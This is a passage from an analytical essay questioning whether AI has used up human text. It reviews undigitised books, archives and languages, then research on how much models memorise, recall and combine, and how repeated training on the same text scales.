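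The order also shows that a company can store a book without training any model on it. Anthropic's engineers chose subsets of the library and kept changing the selection to see what worked best. The court describes two models that were each trained on a different fraction of the scanned print books, though Anthropic may have used more of them since.

Book buying continued in 2026. Reporters for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* hid a tracking device in a book they suspected an AI company would buy, and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there told them that their only work was receiving huge shipments of books, cutting them up and scanning them. So Amazon was still collecting books more than a year and a half after Musk said that AI training had used every book ever written.

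The evidence about other buyers is weaker. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from this December about sellers in several countries. One shop in New York State went from about three online orders a day to dozens. The sellers suspect AI companies, but the buyers often don't identify themselves. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) describes a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles, mostly recent academic books, that a company called 2077AI wanted shipped to China. The company did not answer questions about the purpose. A third story, about the book-data firm ISBNdb, seems to have been wrong. The firm had advertised bulk purchases for AI labs, but it said in a public notice that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

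Libraries have digitised many more books than these companies are known to have bought. Google announced in 2019 that it had digitised more than 40 million books. NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, has 19 million volumes. However, these collections overlap and contain duplicates.

| Collection | Books, millions | Share of Google's 2010 count |
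|---|---|---|
| Google's scans, 2019 | over 40 | 31% |
| HathiTrust, 2026 | 19 | 15% |
| Pirated copies Anthropic downloaded | over 7 | 5% |
| Harvard's public release, 2025 | 0.98 | 0.8% |

Copyright keeps most developers from using the two largest collections. Google owns its scans, and a court must now decide whether it has trained on them. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in July 2026, alleging that it had trained its Gemini models on millions of copyrighted books without permission. If the allegation is true, Google's models have learned from books that its rivals would have to buy and scan one by one.

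Harvard's release is open to anyone who accepts a noncommercial licence, but it contains only 242 billion tokens, under 1% of Qwen3's training set. About 60% of the volumes in the full Harvard collection date from 1820 to 1920. Books that old are still useful for history and literature, but much less so for medicine or engineering.

Commercial buying may have the opposite gap, because some booksellers suspect that AI companies are working through lists of ISBNs, the numbers encoded in a book's barcode. One told 404 Media, as quoted by FlowingData, that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. Taycher notes that publishers only began using ISBNs in the mid-1960s, and mostly in the West. If the booksellers are right, the hardest books to get are those from about 1930 to 1970, which are often still in copyright but too old for an ISBN. Some of these are available as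 reprints or in pirate libraries.

### Archives and closed records

Archives are much further from complete digitisation than books. The US National Archives (2026) holds 13.5 billion pieces of paper and has put 500 million digitised pages in its online catalogue. That is 3.7% of the paper if every sheet is one-sided, and less if many are two-sided. At an assumed 400 tokens a sheet, the whole collection would be about 5 trillion tokens, although a lot of it is presumably forms. The collection includes only records the government chose to keep permanently. The Archives' record centres store another 26 million cubic feet of agency files, and disposed of more than 1.5 million cubic feet in 2023. In Europe, a 2017 survey found that heritage institutions had digitised 22% of their collections on average (infoDOCKET, 2017).

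Other records are already digital but not public. Private messages are the largest category by volume, and medical files may be among the most informative. *A large language model for electronic health records* (Yang et al., 2022) describes a model trained on 82 billion words of notes on about 2 million patients in the University of Florida's health system, or roughly 50,000 tokens per patient. Notes of that length for the whole US population would total about 17 trillion tokens, nearly half of Qwen3's training set. The true figure could be well below that, since hospital patients are sicker than average and doctors often copy old notes into new ones.

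Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much text company documents contain. The best-known public collection of corporate email contains about half a million messages from roughly 150 Enron employees, and researchers have it only because US regulators released it after the company collapsed.

A hospital can still put one patient's file into a model's input, but the model won't learn from it the patterns found across a million files, such as which early complaints tend to precede a rare disease.

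Scientists often leave experiments that did not work unpublished. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 studies run through the same US survey programme. Researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the studies that found no effect, compared with about 4% of those with strong results. A model trained on every published paper would therefore get a misleading picture of what people have tried.

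There is some direct evidence that the missing records of failed experiments are useful. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) typed up their laboratory's old notebooks, including the failed reactions, and trained a small model to predict which conditions would produce crystals. The model's recommendations worked 89% of the time with chemicals the laboratory had not tried before, compared with 78% for the chemists' judgement. The study covered only one narrow kind of reaction.

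### Languages

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese depend on whether they count websites or pages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. That figure comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites, so a one-page site counts as much as an encyclopedia. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages instead and puts Chinese at 19% and English at 20%, though some of its figures are estimates. Among the million most visited sites, it puts Chinese at under 3%.

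The 1.3% figure is a poor guide to how much Chinese text exists, given the fifteenfold disagreement. Chinese developers may still be short of usable text. As Stan points out, the big platforms WeChat and Douyin don't share data with outside developers, so a lot of what Chinese speakers write stays inside apps. Publishers have also started banning AI training.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, autonomous driving and robotics. Judging by that list, the plan aims at least as much to open up industrial and medical records as to find more Chinese prose.

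A model with little training text in one language can still use knowledge it learned in another. For example, it can learn physics from English textbooks and explain it in Chinese. But it cannot learn from English text what people have recorded only in Chinese, such as local court practice or the history of a county.

The shortage of text is clear for smaller languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 Common Crawl release. The 1.7 billion figure is unreliable, because Keenable found speaker counts for only seven of the 122. The list also leaves out most languages, because the software that labels Common Crawl's pages can recognise only about 160 of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. The reference work Ethnologue counts some 3,000 languages that probably have no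 writing system in use.

Some knowledge exists in only one language. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021), in *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants among speakers of 236 indigenous languages in North America, the northwest Amazon and New Guinea. More than three quarters of the uses were known in only one language. The data came from published studies, so these uses had already been written down. Nobody can count the remedies that were never recorded, and an unknown share of all these remedies, recorded or not, may not work.

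### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that some knowledge can't be written down. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face from thousands but usually can't explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he explained that a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and that the slower the bicycle is going, the tighter the curve must be. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the rule does not teach anyone to ride. He also described a machine for blowing light bulbs that worked well in Germany, while an identical one in Hungary failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb. Presumably the Germans had some skill that did not come with the machine.

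Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge that is easy to put into words but that no single person or office has in full. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, he called it "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that stands idle part of the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. The shipper could easily say which steamer has room this week, but he has no reason to publish it, and it will be out of date by next week.

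More training text would supply little of the knowledge Hayek described, because records of last year's half-empty ships don't show which ship has room today. An AI system would need current access to the shipper's bookings or would have to rely on prices. Hayek thought market prices pass on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it.

Polanyi's kind is more open to machine learning, since a model can learn a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules. Language is the clearest case. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't explain, and language models have picked up those rules from text. Software also recognises faces after training on labelled photographs. Polanyi considered a similar case, in which police helped a witness build up a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths. He replied that the witness still could not say how he matched the pictures to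 his memory. His reply supports the claim that people can't put such knowledge into words, but a machine can learn from the witness's choices without a verbal explanation.

The best workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,179 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats and had been trained on past conversations labeled by whether they had gone well. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. The least skilled and newest agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled gained very little. The researchers took this as a sign that the assistant was passing on what the best agents did, which those agents might not have been able to explain.

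The record of a support chat contains everything the agent saw and did, but a video of a glassblower shows only the hands and the glass, not how hard the glassblower is pushing or how the glass feels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. To control a robot arm, the model needed only about 62 more hours of recordings from robots, which included the arm's movements. It could then pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen before. So video contains much of what a machine needs for physical skill. But blowing a flawless bulb is much harder than moving a cup, and this method can't teach skills that were never recorded.

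Together, the leading AI developers have probably trained on most of the good public text that is easy to collect, especially in English. But most of what people know was never in that text, so the premise that AI has used nearly all human intellectual output is false.

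## How much of the text a model stores and can recall

The exhaustion argument also assumes that models have absorbed the text that developers collected. "Absorbed" can mean four things, each more demanding than the last. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

1. A page stating the fact was in the training set.
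2. The model encodes the fact. Given an article about Oasis that breaks off just before the name of the club, it can fill in the name.
3. The model can recall the fact. Asked without any article which band first played at the Boardwalk, it answers Oasis.
4. The model can combine the fact with another one, for instance to say in what year the band that first played at the Boardwalk broke up.

The token totals that developers publish concern only the first sense, which is weak because an average passage leaves almost no trace in a large model. The usual check for whether a passage was in the training set is whether the model predicts it unusually well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that this check becomes less reliable as the training set grows. They predict, from experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, that it does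 no better than guessing on an average passage once a model has been trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter.

### How much a model can hold

To measure storage by itself, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar or subject matter, so a model can predict the next token only if it has stored it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down all the strings with the model's help. That saving is the amount the model had stored.

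The saving grew with the number of strings up to a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

Other set-ups give lower figures. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) got 0.785 bits per parameter with tiny two-layer models that had to memorise random answers. All of these figures describe what training achieved, and a better training method might store more.

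If 3.6 bits also holds for a model with a trillion parameters, which is 50,000 times larger than the largest one in the capacity experiment, that model can store

10^12 parameters × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10^12 bits,

or 450 gigabytes. The fair comparison is with the compressed size of the training text, since a model doesn't need to store what it can predict. Assume that text compresses to 0.7 bits per byte. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies roughly this figure: Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.98 equals 2.9 bits per token, or 0.7 for each of the four bytes in a typical token. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 then come to

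15 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes × 0.7 bits = 4.2 × 10^13 bits,

almost twelve times what the trillion-parameter model can hold. Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10^14 bits, about 230 times what it can hold.

| Parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits each | Share of 15 trillion tokens | Share of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | 0.07% | 0.003% |
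| 70 billion | 32 gigabytes | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 1 trillion | 450 gigabytes | 9% | 0.4% |

The last column understates the share a model could hold, because the effective stock includes repeated readings, which add no new information. The stock contains roughly 100 trillion different tokens, and the trillion-parameter model could hold 1.3% of them. At 2 bits per parameter, all these shares fall by almost half.

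The percentages limit how much text a model can store, which is different from how much knowledge it can store. Much of the information in compressed text presumably records a writer's phrasing, which a model can lose without losing the meaning. A single fact can take very little space. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if it falls within the last five centuries. At that rate, 3.6 × 10^12 bits could hold 400 billion founding years. The real number would be much lower, because a model also has to link each year to the right institution and keep room for grammar and reasoning. Still, a model with far too little room for the text may have room for a large part of the facts in it.

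Morris and colleagues trained models on real web pages. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each passage and got better at predicting text outside its training set. With enough training text, the models reproduced passages from the training set hardly more often than other passages.

### Books that models store word for word

Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their web pages. Real training sets contain many copies of popular works, and models store some of these works almost whole. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others have trained on.

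The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens at each step and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as stored if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because a model almost never reproduces 50 tokens of unfamiliar text exactly. They also ran the test on a novel published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

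Llama 3.1 70B stored more than any other model in the study. It could reproduce about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. For most of the 200 books, the passages it could reproduce covered less than 2% of the text, but they covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", and with some help at the chapter breaks, the model wrote out that whole Harry Potter book nearly word for word.

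The 0.6% matches the table's figure for a 70-billion-parameter model. This is probably a coincidence, since a model uses its capacity for much besides storing exact wording, and Books3 is not typical of the training text. Still, both numbers suggest that models don't store most of their training text word for word.

Repetition seems to explain many of the exceptions. Models from several companies had stored the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people quote all over the web. The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, partly to include popular titles, so well-stored books are probably rarer in the full collection than in their sample. Training choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

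Estimates of how much of a book a model has stored also depend on how much of the book is included in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* with prompts of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. The shorter prompts therefore failed to retrieve most of the text the model had stored.

### Facts that a model encodes but cannot recall

A similar pattern holds for facts. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI ten questions about each fact, eight times with reasoning and eight times without, and collected about 4.5 million answers.

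Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model receives the part of the article that comes before the answer, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task.

Another four questions test what the researchers call knowledge, without giving the model the article. Two run in the same direction as the article (where did Oasis first play?) and two run in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?), each worded differently. The model must be right more than half the time on all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.

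The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results section and Calderon and Yona's (2026) plain-language summary, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. They still could not recall about 11–12% of all the facts.

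The definitions make this gap look bigger than it is. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, both with a long cue, but counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the other tests. But GPT-5 still failed on 17% of its encoded facts when the questions ran only in the same direction as the article, so the scoring explains only part of the gap.

It is a little odd that reasoning helps, because each question is about a single fact and there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Their evidence is that reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that models had not encoded.

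Recall fails more often for less popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63% of those from the unpopular ones.

Models also do worse when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact. Berglund and colleagues described this "reversal curse" in 2024. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. This may overstate what models store, because a multiple-choice question includes the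 correct answer among its options, and the model can check that answer against the fact in the direction it learned.

Making a model bigger helps with encoding more than with recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew from 85% to 23%. Over the same range, the share that it encoded but could not recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. Improving recall would therefore produce a more knowledgeable model from the same text.

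The 95–98% figure is weak evidence about the rest of the training text, because Wikipedia is close to a best case for recall. Developers often include it several times in the training data, and many of its facts also appear on other sites. The researchers kept only facts with a single clear answer, which leaves out disputed ones. Short factual questions also can't show whether a model has learned an argument, a proof or a laboratory method.

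### Rarer facts

Models do worse on tests of more obscure facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest require naming a little-known computer scientist's research field, plus one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, recall scores rose steadily as parameter counts multiplied. At a given size, newer models recalled no more than older ones, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li concludes that better training can fit skills into fewer parameters but can't do the same for arbitrary facts.

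Li threw out questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes the link with size look tidier than it is. This would not obviously hide an improvement over time, so the second finding seems more reliable. However, the test measures only recall, and the models may store some of the facts they failed to recall. Those computer scientists' papers are mostly public, so a larger model could probably learn more of these facts without any new text.

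Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rare facts in the web pages that developers normally throw away. They ran a standard quality filter over a web collection and searched the rejected pages for disagreements, such as one page giving Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another giving it as 27 August. The resulting test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions that a model must answer from memory. An answer is complete if it gives every documented account and nothing false, and it fails if it gives none of them or adds a wrong one.

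| Model | All accounts | Some accounts | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, the best single model | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Best answer from any of 32 models | 81.2% | 18.8% | 0% |

The three best models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, gave at least one account on more than 97% of the questions. Although the facts came from rejected pages, the models could have learned them elsewhere, because the researchers kept a question only if an authoritative public source, such as Wikipedia, also supported each account.

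The low rate of complete answers is also hard to interpret. A model that answers 26 August may have encountered the other date and treated it as a mistake. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points to 45%, so the model must have stored some of the accounts it left out without reasoning. Models also gave complete answers more often when more pages supported the less common account, so frequency seems to matter. The rejected pages therefore probably contain information that models fail to learn, though it is often as minor as an alternative birth date.

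The bottom row of the table, which pools all 32 models, is the one that bears on claims about AI systems as a class. On every question, at least one of the 32 models recalled an account, and on 81.2% of questions, at least one recalled every account. Adding models stopped helping after the 23rd. Some of the gain probably comes from having 32 attempts, and asking Kimi K3 each question 32 times might also have raised its score. The pooled figure also assumes that someone who already knows the right answer picks the best response each time, so a user who consulted all 32 models could not match it. On the remaining 206 questions, no model gave a complete answer, even though each account is on the public web.

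### Combining two facts

Researchers test whether a model can combine facts that it learned separately by asking two-step questions, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. If the model can write out its reasoning, it writes down that Tesla died at 86, then recalls that element 86 is radon. It must do both steps inside the network if it has to answer at once.

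Tests of whether a model can combine facts are easy to design badly, because the model may know the answer without combining them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can guess the answer if her name and "United States" often appear together in its training text. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together.

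Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. Balesni and colleagues (2024) did this with several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining.

Newer models do much better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested models on questions like the one about Tesla, built so that guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% on three-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

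Greenblatt raised Gemini's score by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more computation before it answers but doesn't let it write down intermediate results. Without the numbers, Gemini's two-step score was 46%. Gemini's reasoning also can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and marked any reply that showed reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the score.

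Experiments with small models suggest why combining facts is harder than recalling them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step in training. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long the training went on.

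The researchers traced the failure to which layers retrieve facts. When the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-step question, the lower layers retrieve the first fact. The upper layers would then have to retrieve the second, but they never learned to retrieve that fact. Running the input through the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the second pass could use the facts stored in the lower layers.

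That repair may not work in ordinary pretraining, where a model learns to predict every token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, like related work, trained models only on the answers. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built artificial text with two-step questions whose linking item, the equivalent of Tesla's 86, appeared in no two-step training example. A standard model and one that runs its layers twice each answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed models that pass the linking item to the second run as if it were a word. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly after training on answers alone. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

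At larger scales, models seem to learn to combine facts before they can do so with facts they have stored. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more, then tested them with all the necessary facts in the prompt. For instance, the model had to give Bob's birth year from a prompt that listed three people's birth years and stated that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. Standard 8-billion-parameter models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

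The much more capable Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly when Greenblatt supplied tables of the facts and repeated the question and tables several times. When it had to recall the facts from its parameters, it scored below Opus 4's 31%.

Facts that are common in the training text may be easier for a model to combine, because they appear in many contexts, including as steps towards other conclusions. The evidence is mixed. When Greenblatt switched to facts that he thought were better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. If frequency does help, a result that appears in only one obscure paper would be among the hardest for a model to combine with anything else.

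Written reasoning avoids much of the problem, since a model that writes down "86" only has to recall one fact at a time. But every question in these experiments specifies which facts to connect. Someone trying to make a discovery by combining published findings first has to work out which ones to combine.

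## Learning more from the same text

Models store only a small part of their training text and often fail to recall what they do store, so developers who run out of new text can still try to make models learn more from the text they already have. Computing power for this should be plentiful, since it is growing much faster than the supply of text.

Researchers simulate this future by training models on a small, fixed collection of text with far more computing power than usual, then comparing ways of using that power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) mostly used 200 million tokens, about as much text as 1,600 novels. The Chinchilla rule would pair that much text with a model of 10 million parameters, but they trained models up to 140 times larger.

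### Reading the text again

The simplest option is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models. Their largest comparison was between two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, trained with the same amount of computation. One was trained on 178 billion tokens once, and the other on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

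They summarised their results in a formula. It assumes that a token loses a constant fraction of its value with every repeat, about 6% according to their fit. Adding up all the passes gives

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes.
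- R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fit gave 15.4.

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens and makes four passes, so that R is 3. Then e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and 15.4 × (1 − 0.823) is 2.73. With the first pass included, the four passes are equivalent to 3.73 billion fresh tokens, nearly the full 4 billion.

| Passes over 1 billion tokens | Equivalent fresh text, billion tokens |
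|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

The last row shows the upper limit of D′. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and D′ approaches 16.4 times U. Epoch AI used this law to account for useful repetition in its effective stock. Its multiplier of three to five, which corresponds to roughly three to six passes, is well below that limit.

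When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on only 100 million unique tokens, they got the lowest loss with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes through the data as the Chinchilla rule would suggest. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computing power. They concluded that models trained for one pass "significantly under-utilize their training data". This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a model has absorbed a text after training on it once.

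### When repetition does harm

In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, extra passes over the same text can become useless but never harmful. Real models do get worse when they are trained on the same text too many times, because they overfit, learning accidental details of the training documents at the expense of patterns that carry over to new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula.

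Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modelled the harm directly. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula and counts every repeated token as if it were new, but adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version has one new constant, P:

penalty = P × R × N/U

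N is again the number of parameters, and P was about 0.023. For a model with 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens, the penalty is 0.023 × 7 × 1.25, or about 0.20. This version is approximate, and a more flexible one with four constants gives about 0.135 for the same model. Even so, the simple version explained 95% of the variation among runs with more than one pass, compared with 58% for Muennighoff and colleagues' approach.

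The penalty grows with model size, probably because a larger model has more room for accidental details. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 250-million-parameter model in the example could store 900 million bits. Its 200 million training tokens compress to only about 560 million bits, so the model could memorise the whole collection.

To test the law, Lovelace and colleagues worked out the best model size and number of passes under each of three laws for a given budget, then trained all three designs. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 operations. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

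| Law used to choose the design | Parameters | Passes | Penalty from the simple formula | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 0.29 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 0.26 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues (four constants) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.20 | 17.73 |

The Chinchilla formula counts repeated text as new, even on the tenth pass, so it favours a small model trained for many passes. The winning design used the same computing power to train a model three times as large for three passes. It also did best on average across 19 language tasks, though by a smaller margin.

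Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, that developers short of text should increase the number of passes over it faster than the size of the model. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants used in the 2023 law, which came from another group's training runs and fitted the new runs badly. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' data, the 2023 law also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

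In a newer study, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) avoided choosing a formula by measuring the value of repeated text against actual runs on fresh text. They found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight passes, the average value of the repeated tokens depended heavily on how much training the model had received for its size. It was about 0.65 at 300 training tokens per parameter and zero or below at 5.

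They also confirmed that larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of text is fixed. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. But when they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes over ordinary web pages hardly changed.

Models did far worse when they read each chunk of text several times in a row than when they read the whole collection before repeating any of it. Repeating computer code also did more harm than repeating books, presumably because code is more predictable, so a model runs out of new things to learn from it sooner.

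Developers can repeat scarce text many more times in training if they mix it with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, did more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, many of them combining a small amount of German with unlimited English. The models could usefully train on the German text 15 to 20 times. Tests with French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers gave similar results. The method suits small languages and specialist fields, but it needs fresh general text, so it would not help if that ran out too.

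### Better training methods

Lovelace and colleagues' runs illustrate the exhaustion argument on a small scale. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the computation from 5×10^18 to 10^19 operations made perplexity slightly worse, from 22.9 to 23.1. After they changed one training setting, the same doubling improved perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3.

That setting was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A pattern that recurs in the text keeps pushing the parameters back up, while a detail that appears in one document tends to fade. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70%. It also made models slightly worse when they trained on the text only once, so developers may have had little reason to use the higher value while text was plentiful.

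Kim and colleagues had already found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With the usual setting, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. After they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, every increase in size helped. The fitted curve was

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the standard way.

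Kim and colleagues did better still by training several copies of a model on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of documents, and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters, combined this way, beat the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. They cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that this helps because, when a text contains several clues to the same answer, one model tends to learn only some of them, and different copies learn different ones.

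Their main result is that the full method needs 5.17 times less text than the standard one. They estimated this figure in three steps rather than measuring it directly.

1. For each of four model sizes, they combined up to five copies and extrapolated the loss to an unlimited number of copies.
2. They extrapolated those four estimates to models of unlimited size, which gave a loss of 3.17.
3. They trained standard models on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, drew a curve of their best losses, and read off how much text the standard method would need to reach 3.17. The answer was about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million.

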